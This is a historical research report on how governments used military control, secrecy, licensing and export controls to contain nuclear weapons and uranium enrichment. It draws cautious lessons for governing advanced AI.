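# Military control and criminal licensing of hard-to-build dual-use technologies: the historical record and its bearing on AI

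## What are military control and criminal licensing, and what would count as success?

Military control and criminal licensing are two ways for a government to keep a dangerous technology out of general circulation. Under military control, the armed forces or intelligence agencies own the technology, direct the work on it or classify what people learn from it. Under criminal licensing, an activity needs a government licence, and doing it without one is a crime. Governments often use both. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and in 1946 Congress passed a law that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it. Governments have since applied one or both approaches to uranium enrichment (raising the share of uranium-235, for reactor fuel or weapons), to dangerous pathogens and, for some decades, to ciphers.

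Interest in this history has grown because some writers on AI policy want to treat the most capable AI systems in a similar way. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI has uses across the whole economy, is digital and hard to detect, and comes largely from private firms. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, since we can learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That seems right, but it requires knowing what the nuclear policy achieved.

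People who say a technology was "contained" may mean that private builders did not build it, that rival states did not acquire it, or that the controlling state kept its own programme safe. These are separate achievements, so a government can keep every private citizen out of a field and still fail to stop a foreign power from acquiring the technology within a few years.

### Dual use, and what makes a technology hard to build

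A dual-use technology has both civilian and weapons uses. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), gives a more formal definition in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*. It defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. Both definitions are broad, and Vaynman and Volpe note in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology is dual use to some degree, so states want to limit the weapons without giving up the civilian benefits.

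The difficulty of building a technology limits who can build it. In a CIA journal article, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what a country needs for a nuclear weapon besides the will: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists and chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions that can manage a very large construction project, and sites for building and testing. Such requirements fall into five categories: materials, equipment, money, time and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and from colleagues rather than from documents.

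Governments can control some of these parts more easily than others. Materials and large equipment are physical, so officials can guard them, count them and refuse to sell them. Money and time mostly determine who can try. The workforce that built the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, peaked at 45,000, and no private group could have hidden or paid that many people. Tacit knowledge is hard to control because people carry it in their heads.

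### The argument from tacit knowledge

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that designing a nuclear weapon depends on tacit knowledge more than most people realize. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", a definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of the argument, they used the example of riding a bicycle. Most people can do it, but few can explain how, and nobody teaches a child with a list of instructions. They argued that if weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them back would have to do something closer to inventing them again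 than to copying them.

The article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), starts its evidence with Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The physicists thought that once they had the nuclear material, the rest would be easy. A plan from late 1942 provided for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered around 3,000. Part of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much came from engineering problems that had looked trivial on paper.

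The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of US weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer models only approximate reality, and that the judgement needed to use them comes from live tests and years of working with experienced colleagues. Most of the interviewees opposed a treaty banning tests that was then under discussion, so many had a reason to say this. But the minority who favoured the ban agreed about the role of judgement, which makes the testimony harder to dismiss. Dennis adds that the US laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about fifty people at that level.

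Another measure is how quickly other countries followed. The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology, and the durations are calculated from them. The chronology also covers Israel and Pakistan, but their dates are too uncertain to compare.

| Programme | Began | First test | Years | Attempt to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes, from stolen documents |
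| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes, with veterans of Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No evidence of one |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No evidence of one |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 | Unclear |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 (weapon, no test) | 8 | Unclear |

The Soviet and British cases matter most. Soviet designers had a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, and Stalin gave them whatever priority they asked for. They still took slightly longer than the Americans had. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos. In 1944 it planned for an atomic research establishment of under 400 staff, but by 1952 it employed over 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

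This is limited evidence. Every national programme in the table had to produce its own nuclear material as well as design a weapon, and nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. Britain's programme was short of resources, and other parts of the government were slow to release skilled staff to it. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, the first tests outside the United States all worked, which they concede is evidence against a strong form of their thesis. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb made that step faster than the Americans had. People working on later programmes also knew from the start, without any spying, that a bomb was possible.

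Iraq is perhaps the better test, because by the 1980s much of the equipment was for sale. Iraq bought widely from Western companies, collected the published science and had computer programs relevant to weapons, but after about fifteen years it had no bomb. Its main weakness was a lack of skilled people, although Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 had also closed off one route to a bomb.

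Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, and the evidence roughly supports this. The lack causes a delay, which shrinks over the years. Dennis's example is PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. When a technology stops requiring a rare skill, a control that relied on that rarity weakens even if the law stays the same.

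### Four instruments, and whom each one binds

State ownership under the military or the intelligence services binds the soldiers, employees and contractors inside the programme, because the state commands them, pays them and can dismiss them. It doesn't directly restrict outsiders with the same idea, though a state that buys up the scarce materials and hires most of the experts may leave them with little to work with.

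Classification mainly binds people to whom the government has entrusted a secret. It doesn't ordinarily bind someone who works out the same information alone. Restricted Data, the US legal category that the 1946 law created for nuclear weapons and related information, is the exception because it covers such information no matter who creates it. The government's power to enforce this proved limited in 1979, when the US Department of Energy went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing one writer's conjectures about the hydrogen bomb. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the attempt failed, drew attention to the article and in effect officially confirmed some of the guesses.

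Criminal licensing has its widest reach within a country, where it binds every person and company, including those who never signed an agreement or saw a secret. Under US law on select agents, for example, only registered laboratories and cleared people may hold the listed pathogens and toxins. Such licensing generally does not apply abroad, and it may bind the government's own programme only loosely, because the state then issues licences to itself.

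Export controls bind sellers, limiting what foreigners can buy while leaving domestic use mostly unrestricted. The regulations that BIS describes cover exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, and they apply to more than dual-use items. A foreign government can avoid these controls by making the item itself or finding a less careful supplier.

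None of the four binds a foreign state the way a statute binds a citizen. Governments can bind one another by treaty, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, and each member can break it on its own territory.

### What "underground" can mean

Underground development is work that its builders hide from the authority that forbids or regulates it. Sometimes the builders are a private group that breaks domestic law and hides from the police. Such a group has few people and little money, and one informer can end its project.

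A state that breaks a treaty is in a much stronger position because it controls the police, can spend public money without explaining why, and can punish employees who talk. Only inspectors and foreign intelligence services are likely to catch it. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a biological weapons programme for years after signing a ban.

Builders may also move to another country, where the same work may be legal or even subsidised, so they may not need to hide it. The government that wrote the rule then loses its power over the work and often its ability to monitor it.

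A government may also hide a programme from its own public without breaking any law or treaty, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that every nuclear weapons programme since China's had been covert. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most states promise not to build nuclear weapons, so their secrecy broke no promise under it. Counting these programmes as evasions of a ban would inflate the number of evasions, but they still belong in the history because they show how often states manage to work in secret.

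### Six tests of success

Whether a control worked depends on which of these questions one asks:

1. Did it prevent development by those it was meant to exclude?
2. If they got there anyway, did it delay them, and by how long compared with what would have happened without it?
3. Did the technology stay with a few actors?
4. Could the authorities, or other states, still see who was working on it?
5. Was the permitted programme itself safe from accidents, theft and misuse?
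6. What did the control cost in civilian research, trade, medicine or energy?

Visibility is the factor people forget. Vaynman and Volpe argue that dual use makes arms control difficult mainly by affecting what states can find out about one another. Who is looking also matters. South Africa hid its bomb programme from the public until 1993, but Mackenzie and Spinardi report that US intelligence could follow it in reasonable detail.

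Saying that a measure "worked" means almost nothing without naming the test, because a measure can do well on one test by doing badly on another. A harsh ban may discourage most builders and drive the rest into hiding. Secrecy may slow a rival but also keep independent experts away from a dangerous plant. Zaidi and Dafoe, in a work that Hatz reviews, warn that secrecy can damage deliberation inside an organisation and the trust that states need to cooperate.

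### Why the evidence is weak

A secret programme that succeeded completely would not appear in any history. The known cases are those that somebody confessed, leaked, detected or bombed. Outsiders know Iraq's programme in detail because Iraq lost a war in 1991 and had to admit inspectors. This skews the sample towards failures, though nobody can say by how much. The bias is probably small for nuclear arsenals, which need large plants that are hard to hide, but it could be large for work that fits in an ordinary laboratory.

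There are also very few cases. MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology has nine countries, and they are not independent, because the later ones learned from the earlier ones and sometimes got help from them. Governments used several instruments at once. The United States controlled nuclear technology through ownership, secrecy, licensing and export control, so its experience is weak evidence of what any one of them would have done alone.

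Even well-documented episodes are open to dispute. Hatz compares two studies of early nuclear secrecy. Grace examined the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to persuade colleagues to keep fission research quiet and found limited or ambiguous success. Ord examined Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and was more sceptical. Both studies concern secrecy, but Grace was judging a voluntary silence among scientists and Ord a military security system.

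The worst problem in judging success is explaining why something hasn't happened. No private group is known to have built a nuclear weapon. The law may have prevented it, since governments guard the material and imprison people who trade in it. The task may also be too hard. Every demonstrably successful effort that MacKenzie and Spinardi knew of took several years and large industrial plants, with hundreds of designers wherever the numbers were available. Or perhaps hardly anyone wanted to build one. MacKenzie and Spinardi knew of nobody who had tried to build a crude bomb by a short cut, and a group bent on killing has easier means. Experts have also disagreed about how hard the task is. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that anyone who had the material could build a crude weapon. Edward Teller, who had worked on both the atomic and the hydrogen bomb, called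 the idea a myth. Taylor later put his name to a less alarming analysis that stressed the skills such a group would need.

The same blank record fits all three explanations, but evidence about attempts could distinguish them. If the law is responsible, police should occasionally arrest people who had made some progress, and attempts should be more common where enforcement is poor. If difficulty is responsible, rich and determined groups should fail even when nobody interferes. If the cause is lack of interest, there should be hardly any attempts anywhere. The explanations also overlap, because a law that restricts access to the material works by making the task harder.

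## Did army control and secrecy contain the atomic bomb?

Army control and secrecy mostly failed to keep the bomb from rival states. The Soviet Union tested one four years after the United States did, and Britain followed in 1952. No private group is known to have built one, but secrecy probably contributed little to that. The bomb programmes were often unsafe, partly because they were secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who wrote the main history of the American system, *Restricted Data* (2021), calls nuclear secrecy "a regime". RJISSF, a forum of security historians, quotes his definition of it as the ideas, activities and organisations that result in some people knowing things and others not.

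### How the army ran the Manhattan Project

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before the army did. From 1940 Szilárd and others held back papers on fission. Bernstein notes in *Secrets* that the discoverers of plutonium kept the details out of print until after the war. One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes an Oak Ridge history saying that German physicists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. If so, withholding that one paper may have hurt the German project more than any of the army's later precautions. But the project was small and might have failed anyway.

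The army took charge in 1942, when its Corps of Engineers created the Manhattan District in the summer and General Leslie Groves took command in September. The project spent about $2 billion, most of it on the plants that made the nuclear material at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and very few knew what they were making. Groves divided the work into compartments so people learned only what their task required. His security officers also listened to telephone calls and read letters.

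In June 1943 the Office of Censorship, a civilian wartime agency, asked editors not to print anything about uranium or atomic energy. Compliance was voluntary, and most editors went along. Congress funded the bomb project, though only a handful of its leaders knew what the money was for. Harry Truman learned the details after he became president in April 1945. Stalin had reportedly known of the project long before that, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Project* (2019).

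Groves also tried to corner the world's uranium supply. The Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American body, quickly gained control of sources outside the United States. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says Groves claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium.

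The secrecy held against Germany. In the summer of 1945 the British were holding Germany's leading nuclear physicists in a bugged country house. When the BBC reported the bombing of Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent of them, at first refused to believe it. If Germany had had a good source inside the Manhattan Project, it would surely have told Heisenberg something.

### The fight over who should own the atom

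After the war, the army needed a law to keep control of the atomic program it had built. In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that War Department lawyers had drafted. It proposed a commission of nine part-time members and an administrator who would hold day-to-day power. Serving officers could fill any of these posts, and people who broke the security rules would face long prison sentences. May's committee held one day of hearings and expected to finish quickly.

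Many of the project's scientists opposed the bill. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, and a few other senior figures endorsed it, but younger colleagues at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations and went to Washington to lobby against it. They feared that officers would run peacetime physics the way Groves had run the wartime project, and that a scientist might go to prison for an ordinary conversation. Truman withdrew his support for the bill. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that provided for five full-time civilian commissioners and was much more favorable to publishing research.

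McMahon's side won on ownership but lost much of the argument over secrecy. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had reached into atomic research, the Senate committee toughened the bill. It renamed the section "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and added a Military Liaison Committee, through which the armed forces could follow the work of the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and object to it. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and the AEC took over from the army at the start of 1947.

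The Act created a state monopoly. The commission owned all fissionable material in the country and nearly every plant that could make it. Companies could run those plants as contractors but could not own the material or patent weapons. Restricted Data covered weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power, so civilian reactor research was secret until the commission released it. Someone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could be sentenced to death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it, or to twenty years in prison if the intent was to help a foreign country.

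Civilian control therefore changed who gave the orders but left most of the secrecy in place. It may even have left the government less informed about its own arsenal. According to *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, top decision-makers outside the AEC, including Truman, did not know the size of the American stockpile as it grew.

### What had already leaked

The Soviet Union had much of the information the Act protected before Congress wrote it. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's security forces, despite all their surveillance, caught no spy at Los Alamos. Researchers have since identified four: Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British delegation; Ted Hall, an American physicist who offered his services to the Soviet Union at 19; David Greenglass, a machinist; and Oscar Seborer, an engineer whose role stayed hidden for 70 years, according to the Moscow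 Times. American codebreakers exposed Fuchs by reading Soviet cables, and he confessed in January 1950. The FBI had a good idea of what Hall had done but not enough evidence for a clean case, and he died a free man.

Compartmentalization didn't stop Fuchs from spying, because the project needed him to work across compartments. Oppenheimer insisted on open scientific discussion within Los Alamos, and the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* describes how Oppenheimer drew Fuchs into talks on every aspect of the work. Fuchs ended up knowing more than most of his colleagues. Stricter compartmentalization might have limited the damage, but it would also have slowed the design of the bomb, and Groves accepted the risk because the country was at war.

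Besides describing the bomb, Fuchs gave the Soviet Union measurements of plutonium when its physicists had no samples to measure. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, copied the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly. Kurchatov could not reveal where his information came from, so colleagues credited him with remarkable intuition.

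Stolen information was of little use to the Soviet Union until its leaders cared about it. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, when the German army was approaching the city, and nobody acted on it. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trap. Stalin made the bomb his top priority only after Hiroshima. A few days after the bombing, the US government published a history of the project. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein 2012) describes this as a delicate use of openness. Groves hoped that an official account would mark out what people could discuss, but Soviet planners also found it a useful guide to which methods had worked.

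By most estimates, spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Burr (2009) gives that figure, citing Holloway's book, and Carnegie Corporation (1995) reports Holloway's view as "months or even years". History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. The highest estimate comes from a Los Alamos veteran writing for the Hoover Institution, who suggested three years, or perhaps twenty. Twenty years is hard to believe, because Soviet physicists had worked on chain reactions since 1939, and Holloway thinks they could have built a bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly.

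Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure how much time espionage saved, because Soviet scientists redid all the work themselves. He also notes that most of the effort in making a bomb goes into the nuclear material, which favours the lower estimates. Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947, but the date slipped to August 1949. Holloway also mentions trouble producing plutonium, including a year when the first production reactor was out of action. A stolen bomb design saves no time while the designers are waiting for plutonium, although stolen information about producing it might.

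If spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, perfect secrecy would have prolonged the American monopoly by about that much, until 1950 or 1951. Groves might have accepted that, since Wellerstein explains that the better-informed generals never expected secrecy to deny anyone the bomb for good, only to make building it slower and more expensive. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, applies the point to AI. As Hatz summarises him, he expects key ideas to leak even under security like that of Los Alamos, which would leave a leading AI project little time for safety work before its rivals caught up.

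### Why Washington expected 1953

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. On 20 September, the CIA produced a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

The agency's forecasts became "more precise but less accurate" (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). In October 1946, when its analysts knew less, they guessed that the Soviet bomb would come between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953, with mid-1950 as the earliest possible date.

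Much of the error came from trusting the West's uranium monopoly. Soviet security made it nearly impossible to follow the research directly, so the analysts based their estimates on the supply of uranium ore. Pre-war geological surveys showed no high-grade uranium in the Soviet Union, and the West had bought up the rest and restricted exports of related equipment. The analysts concluded that Soviet plants must be short of everything.

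The analysts had good evidence that their estimate of Soviet uranium was too low. In early 1947 a source in a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was shipping 30 tons of highly purified calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure, in such quantities, had no use outside uranium production, and shipping papers showed some of it going to a known Soviet uranium plant. The analysts calculated that using this much calcium would require far more uranium than the Soviet Union was believed to have, but they left their uranium estimate unchanged.

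The Soviet Union really was short of uranium. In August 1945, according to Holloway, its leadership did not know where its supply would come from. It searched and found large deposits in East Germany in 1946 and others in Soviet territory. By 1951 the atomic project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them prospecting or mining. According to the New York Review of Books, mines in Central Asia used prison labour. A dictatorship that puts a weapon ahead of everything else can devote a great deal of labour and other resources to getting around a chokepoint.

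The uranium policy imposed a heavy cost on the Soviet Union and delayed it somewhat, but it also led American officials into a mistake. Because they had gone to great trouble to deny the Soviets uranium, they assumed the Soviets didn't have it. The historian Vince Houghton offers another explanation for the mistake in a book that Jackson introduces in *Book Review Roundtable*. He argues that American nuclear intelligence had succeeded against Germany because Groves controlled all of it, and that the later effort was too scattered. Steury also suggests that analysts trained as scientists may have distrusted spies' reports.

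Physical detection worked much better than forecasting. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. Within three weeks laboratories had confirmed that the dust came from a Soviet plutonium bomb, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. Stalin had wanted to keep it secret and apparently did not know that such a detection system existed.

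The end of the monopoly sped up the competition. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) recounts that four days after Fuchs signed his confession, Truman told the AEC to continue work on the hydrogen bomb, and that the Fuchs revelations definitely influenced his next directive. The Soviet government had had a report recommending its own hydrogen bomb since the summer of 1949 but had not acted on it. After newspapers reported Truman's decision, Beria called for draft orders, and Stalin signed them before the end of February 1950.

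### Britain's bomb and the return of private firms

The 1946 Act also shut out Britain, an ally. British physicists had shown in 1941 that a bomb was practical, shared their work with Washington and then joined the Manhattan Project. The Act ended nearly all exchange of nuclear information, and in January 1947 the British government decided to build a bomb alone. It tested one off the coast of Australia in October 1952.

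Britain is a poor test of whether secrecy can stop a newcomer, because so many of its designers had worked at Los Alamos. Fuchs helped them until his arrest. But it does show the limits of a secrecy law passed after foreign scientists have gone home with what they know. For several years the law kept American design information from Britain while the Soviet Union had a good deal of it. Congress did not allow full cooperation with Britain on weapons again until 1958, after the British had also tested a hydrogen bomb.

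By 1954 the state monopoly on civilian nuclear energy was hard to defend. Two other countries had the bomb, and both were building reactors to generate electricity. President Eisenhower had proposed in December 1953 that governments share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. American companies wanted to build power stations, but they would not invest while they could not own the reactors or read the technical information needed to build them.

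The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms own and operate reactors under an AEC licence. Companies could apply for access to some Restricted Data and hold patents on civilian inventions. The government kept its monopoly on weapons, its controls on Restricted Data and, until 1964, its ownership of the fuel. Civilian reactors had moved from state ownership to criminal licensing, since running one without a licence was an offence.

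The AEC was now supposed to both promote and police the nuclear industry. Critics said it neglected the policing, and in 1974 Congress abolished the agency and gave licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Secrecy about peaceful research also weakened under competition. In 1956 Kurchatov visited Harwell, the British nuclear research centre, and lectured on Soviet work in controlled fusion, a subject Western governments still classified. That made it harder for them to justify keeping fusion research secret from their own scientists.

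### Could a private group have done it from the library?

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tried to find out how much secrecy hindered other countries from designing an atomic bomb. It hired physicists with new doctorates, no weapons experience and no access to classified information, and asked them to design a bomb with a militarily useful yield using public sources. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, and Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry about which country would get the bomb next.

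When Dobson and Selden wanted to test an idea, they described the test in writing, and Livermore's specialists worked out what would have happened and told them. By 1967, after roughly three person-years of work, the pair had a design for the harder of the two wartime types of bomb. The laboratory judged it credible, and Dobson later said officials had told him it would have worked.

This is strong evidence that by the mid-1960s secrecy no longer kept a competent physicist from designing a bomb on paper. It is weaker evidence about building one, because the two men had no nuclear material and made nothing. They also had help that an outsider would lack, since people with years of experience answered their questions, and they could tell from the answers which ideas were worth pursuing. The experiment narrows MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge, which still applies to turning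 a design into a working object but applies less to the design itself.

The government still tried to defend the secret in court, suing *The Progressive* in 1979 under the Atomic Energy Act. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written the disputed article from public sources and interviews. In March a federal judge ordered the magazine not to publish it, and the order lasted six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur researcher covering much of the same ground, and the government dropped the case.

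No higher court has ever ruled on whether the government may suppress nuclear information that a private citizen has worked out alone. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether something Morland could uncover had been a secret at all. Mark and Scher note that American courts presume such bans on publication unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The power to suppress privately generated nuclear information still exists, and according to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), the government last used it in 2001.

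The Livermore result casts doubt on Mark and Scher's suggestion that the secrecy may have worked indirectly. They cite the lack of widely publicised reports of a nuclear weapon in private hands. But if two beginners could produce a credible design in less than three years, something else has been stopping private groups, probably the difficulty of getting nuclear material, which takes large plants to make and is guarded by governments.

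That guard has been good but has had gaps. In 1965 the AEC found that a licensed private plant at Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for roughly 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Part of it later turned up in the building's pipes and floors. Some investigators suspected that the rest had gone to Israel, but nobody has proved it. The episode shows that officials could lose track of dangerous quantities under a system that was strict on paper. It doesn't show that licensing is worse than state ownership, because government plants had unexplained losses as well.

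States have guarded finished weapons better. No government has reported the theft of one, and from the 1960s the United States fitted coded locks to many of its weapons so that a thief or a rogue officer could not easily use them. The Defense Department has, however, listed 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. In 1958 a bomber dropped a weapon off the coast of Georgia, and the Navy never found it. In 1961 another bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer who later reviewed the crash concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding.

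### What secrecy did to safety

Withholding information from workers endangered them from the start. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that during the war a colleague from Los Alamos visited Oak Ridge and saw staff storing enriched uranium without knowing that too much in one place could set off a deadly chain reaction. The army had not told them what the material was for. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there knew how it worked, and the officer in charge agreed to let them be told. Nobody died, but the security rule gave way to the safety warning only because an outsider with unusual standing intervened.

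Others had no such advocate. Between 1945 and 1947 doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then the AEC injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body handles it. Almost none of the patients knew what they were receiving. In 1994 President Clinton appointed an advisory committee to investigate. It reported in October 1995 that the government had sponsored about 4,000 radiation experiments on people over three decades. Most used tiny doses that probably did no harm. But the committee also found that officials had kept documents secret to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment, when national security did not require it. Officials stated those reasons explicitly in a 1947 AEC instruction.

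The committee also examined the Green Run, in which Hanford deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine on the night of 2 December 1949, three months after the Soviet test. The Air Force wanted to practise detecting plutonium production from the air. The weather was worse than expected, and the iodine settled on farms and towns across the region. Nobody warned the residents, who learned of it in 1986, when the Department of Energy made old documents public.

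But the Green Run released much less radioactive iodine than Hanford's ordinary operations. A later government study estimated that the plant had released about 685,000 curies of the same iodine between 1944 and 1947, because it was processing fuel quickly and without good filters. Local children drank milk from cows that had grazed where the iodine settled. The plant's managers monitored the contamination and told the public there was no danger.

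The Soviet record is far worse. From 1949, the Mayak plutonium complex in the Urals dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, where some 28,000 people lived along the banks. On 29 September 1957, a tank of waste at Mayak exploded after its cooling failed. The accident, known as the Kyshtym disaster after a nearby town, contaminated thousands of square kilometres. Over the next two years, the authorities moved about 10,000 people without explaining why, many of them after months of eating contaminated food. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist in exile, revealed the disaster in 1976, but some Western experts initially dismissed his account. The Soviet government admitted the accident in 1989.

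Haste explains much of this. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (Holloway 2004), a review of a Russian book on the subject, attributes the environmental damage and the neglect of workers' health to the determination to get results quickly. An open project in the same hurry would also have cut corners, but secrecy removed the people who might have objected and kept the victims from protecting themselves.

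Less than two weeks after Kyshtym, a British reactor making plutonium for bombs caught fire at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England. The British programme was also military and hurried, and the prime minister kept the inquiry's full report secret for thirty years. But he could not hide the fire, and within days the authorities banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland.

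## Did secrecy and controls stop the spread of uranium enrichment?

By the mid-1960s a competent physicist could design an atomic bomb from public sources, so the main remaining obstacle was getting the nuclear material, either plutonium made in a reactor or enriched uranium. From 1960 the United States and its allies used secrecy and export controls to try to stop enrichment from spreading. These measures probably delayed countries with some industry by two or three years, and poor countries by longer, but they did not stop the spread. At least twenty countries have built or acquired the gas centrifuge, the fast-spinning machine that made enrichment cheap, though very few of them went on to build a bomb.

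### How the centrifuge shrank the plant

Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. The rest is chemically identical but slightly heavier, so an enrichment plant has to sort atoms by weight. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge did this by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers repeatedly. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), says the plant employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered forty-four acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

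A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards. One machine achieves little, so a plant links many in a cascade. By the 1960s, Kemp writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run off a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

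Kemp compares a very large plant with a very small one. A fairer measure of the centrifuge itself is the electricity it saves over diffusion, which Breakthrough Journal's *Don't Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)* puts at about 90 per cent. But plant size still matters, because a diffusion plant has to be huge to be useful, whereas a government that wants only a few bombs can use a small centrifuge plant.

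Small centrifuge plants are also hard to find, partly because they use little power. According to Physics Today (2008), a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, about the same as a building used to prepare food, while the old diffusion plants used 10,000. The technology is also dual-use. Any country with a nuclear power station can say it wants centrifuges to make fuel, but a plant large enough to supply one commercial reactor could instead make uranium for dozens of weapons a year.

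The United States nearly developed the centrifuge during the Second World War. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein 2012) draws on a history by Kemp to explain why the effort failed. In 1941 the centrifuge received nearly four times as much money as diffusion. The physicist Jesse Beams's laboratory at the University of Virginia did all the work, and its machines kept breaking down. The Manhattan Project dropped them in 1944, and American officials concluded that centrifuges were not worth the trouble.

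The Soviet Union then set captured German and Austrian scientists to work on the problem. Two of them, Max Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe, solved it with a few clever but ordinary pieces of engineering. Kemp found that most of these dated from around 1900. So for about fifteen years, Washington mistook a poorly developed design for an inherently difficult technology. Anyone who relies on a technology's difficulty to stop its spread can make the same mistake, because one team may fail for reasons that don't apply to the next.

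### From open research to a gentlemen's agreement

American officials began blocking centrifuge sales to other countries before they thought the machines very dangerous. In 1954 Brazil secretly sent three chemists to West Germany, which was still under Allied occupation, to learn from Wilhelm Groth, a veteran of the wartime German nuclear project. Brazil also applied openly to buy three small centrifuges from a German firm. The three machines would have taken many years to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, but the State Department objected and the occupation authorities refused the sale. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) recounts that Brazil obtained its centrifuges a few years later, after the occupation ended and West Germany could decide for itself.

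Meanwhile, the best new work was public. The Soviet Union released Zippe in 1956, and American intelligence officers soon found him. The Atomic Energy Commission hired him to repeat his Soviet work in an unclassified project at the University of Virginia. West German and Dutch researchers, who wanted cheap reactor fuel, were also publishing.

The Commission became alarmed in the winter of 1959–60. Its research director told officials from the CIA, the State and Defense Departments and the White House that some twenty countries could build a plant making enough uranium for about ten weapons a year. Union Carbide, which ran Oak Ridge for the Commission, reported that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult" to build. In 1961 an Oak Ridge chemist rated the chances of finding a deliberately hidden plant as very poor.

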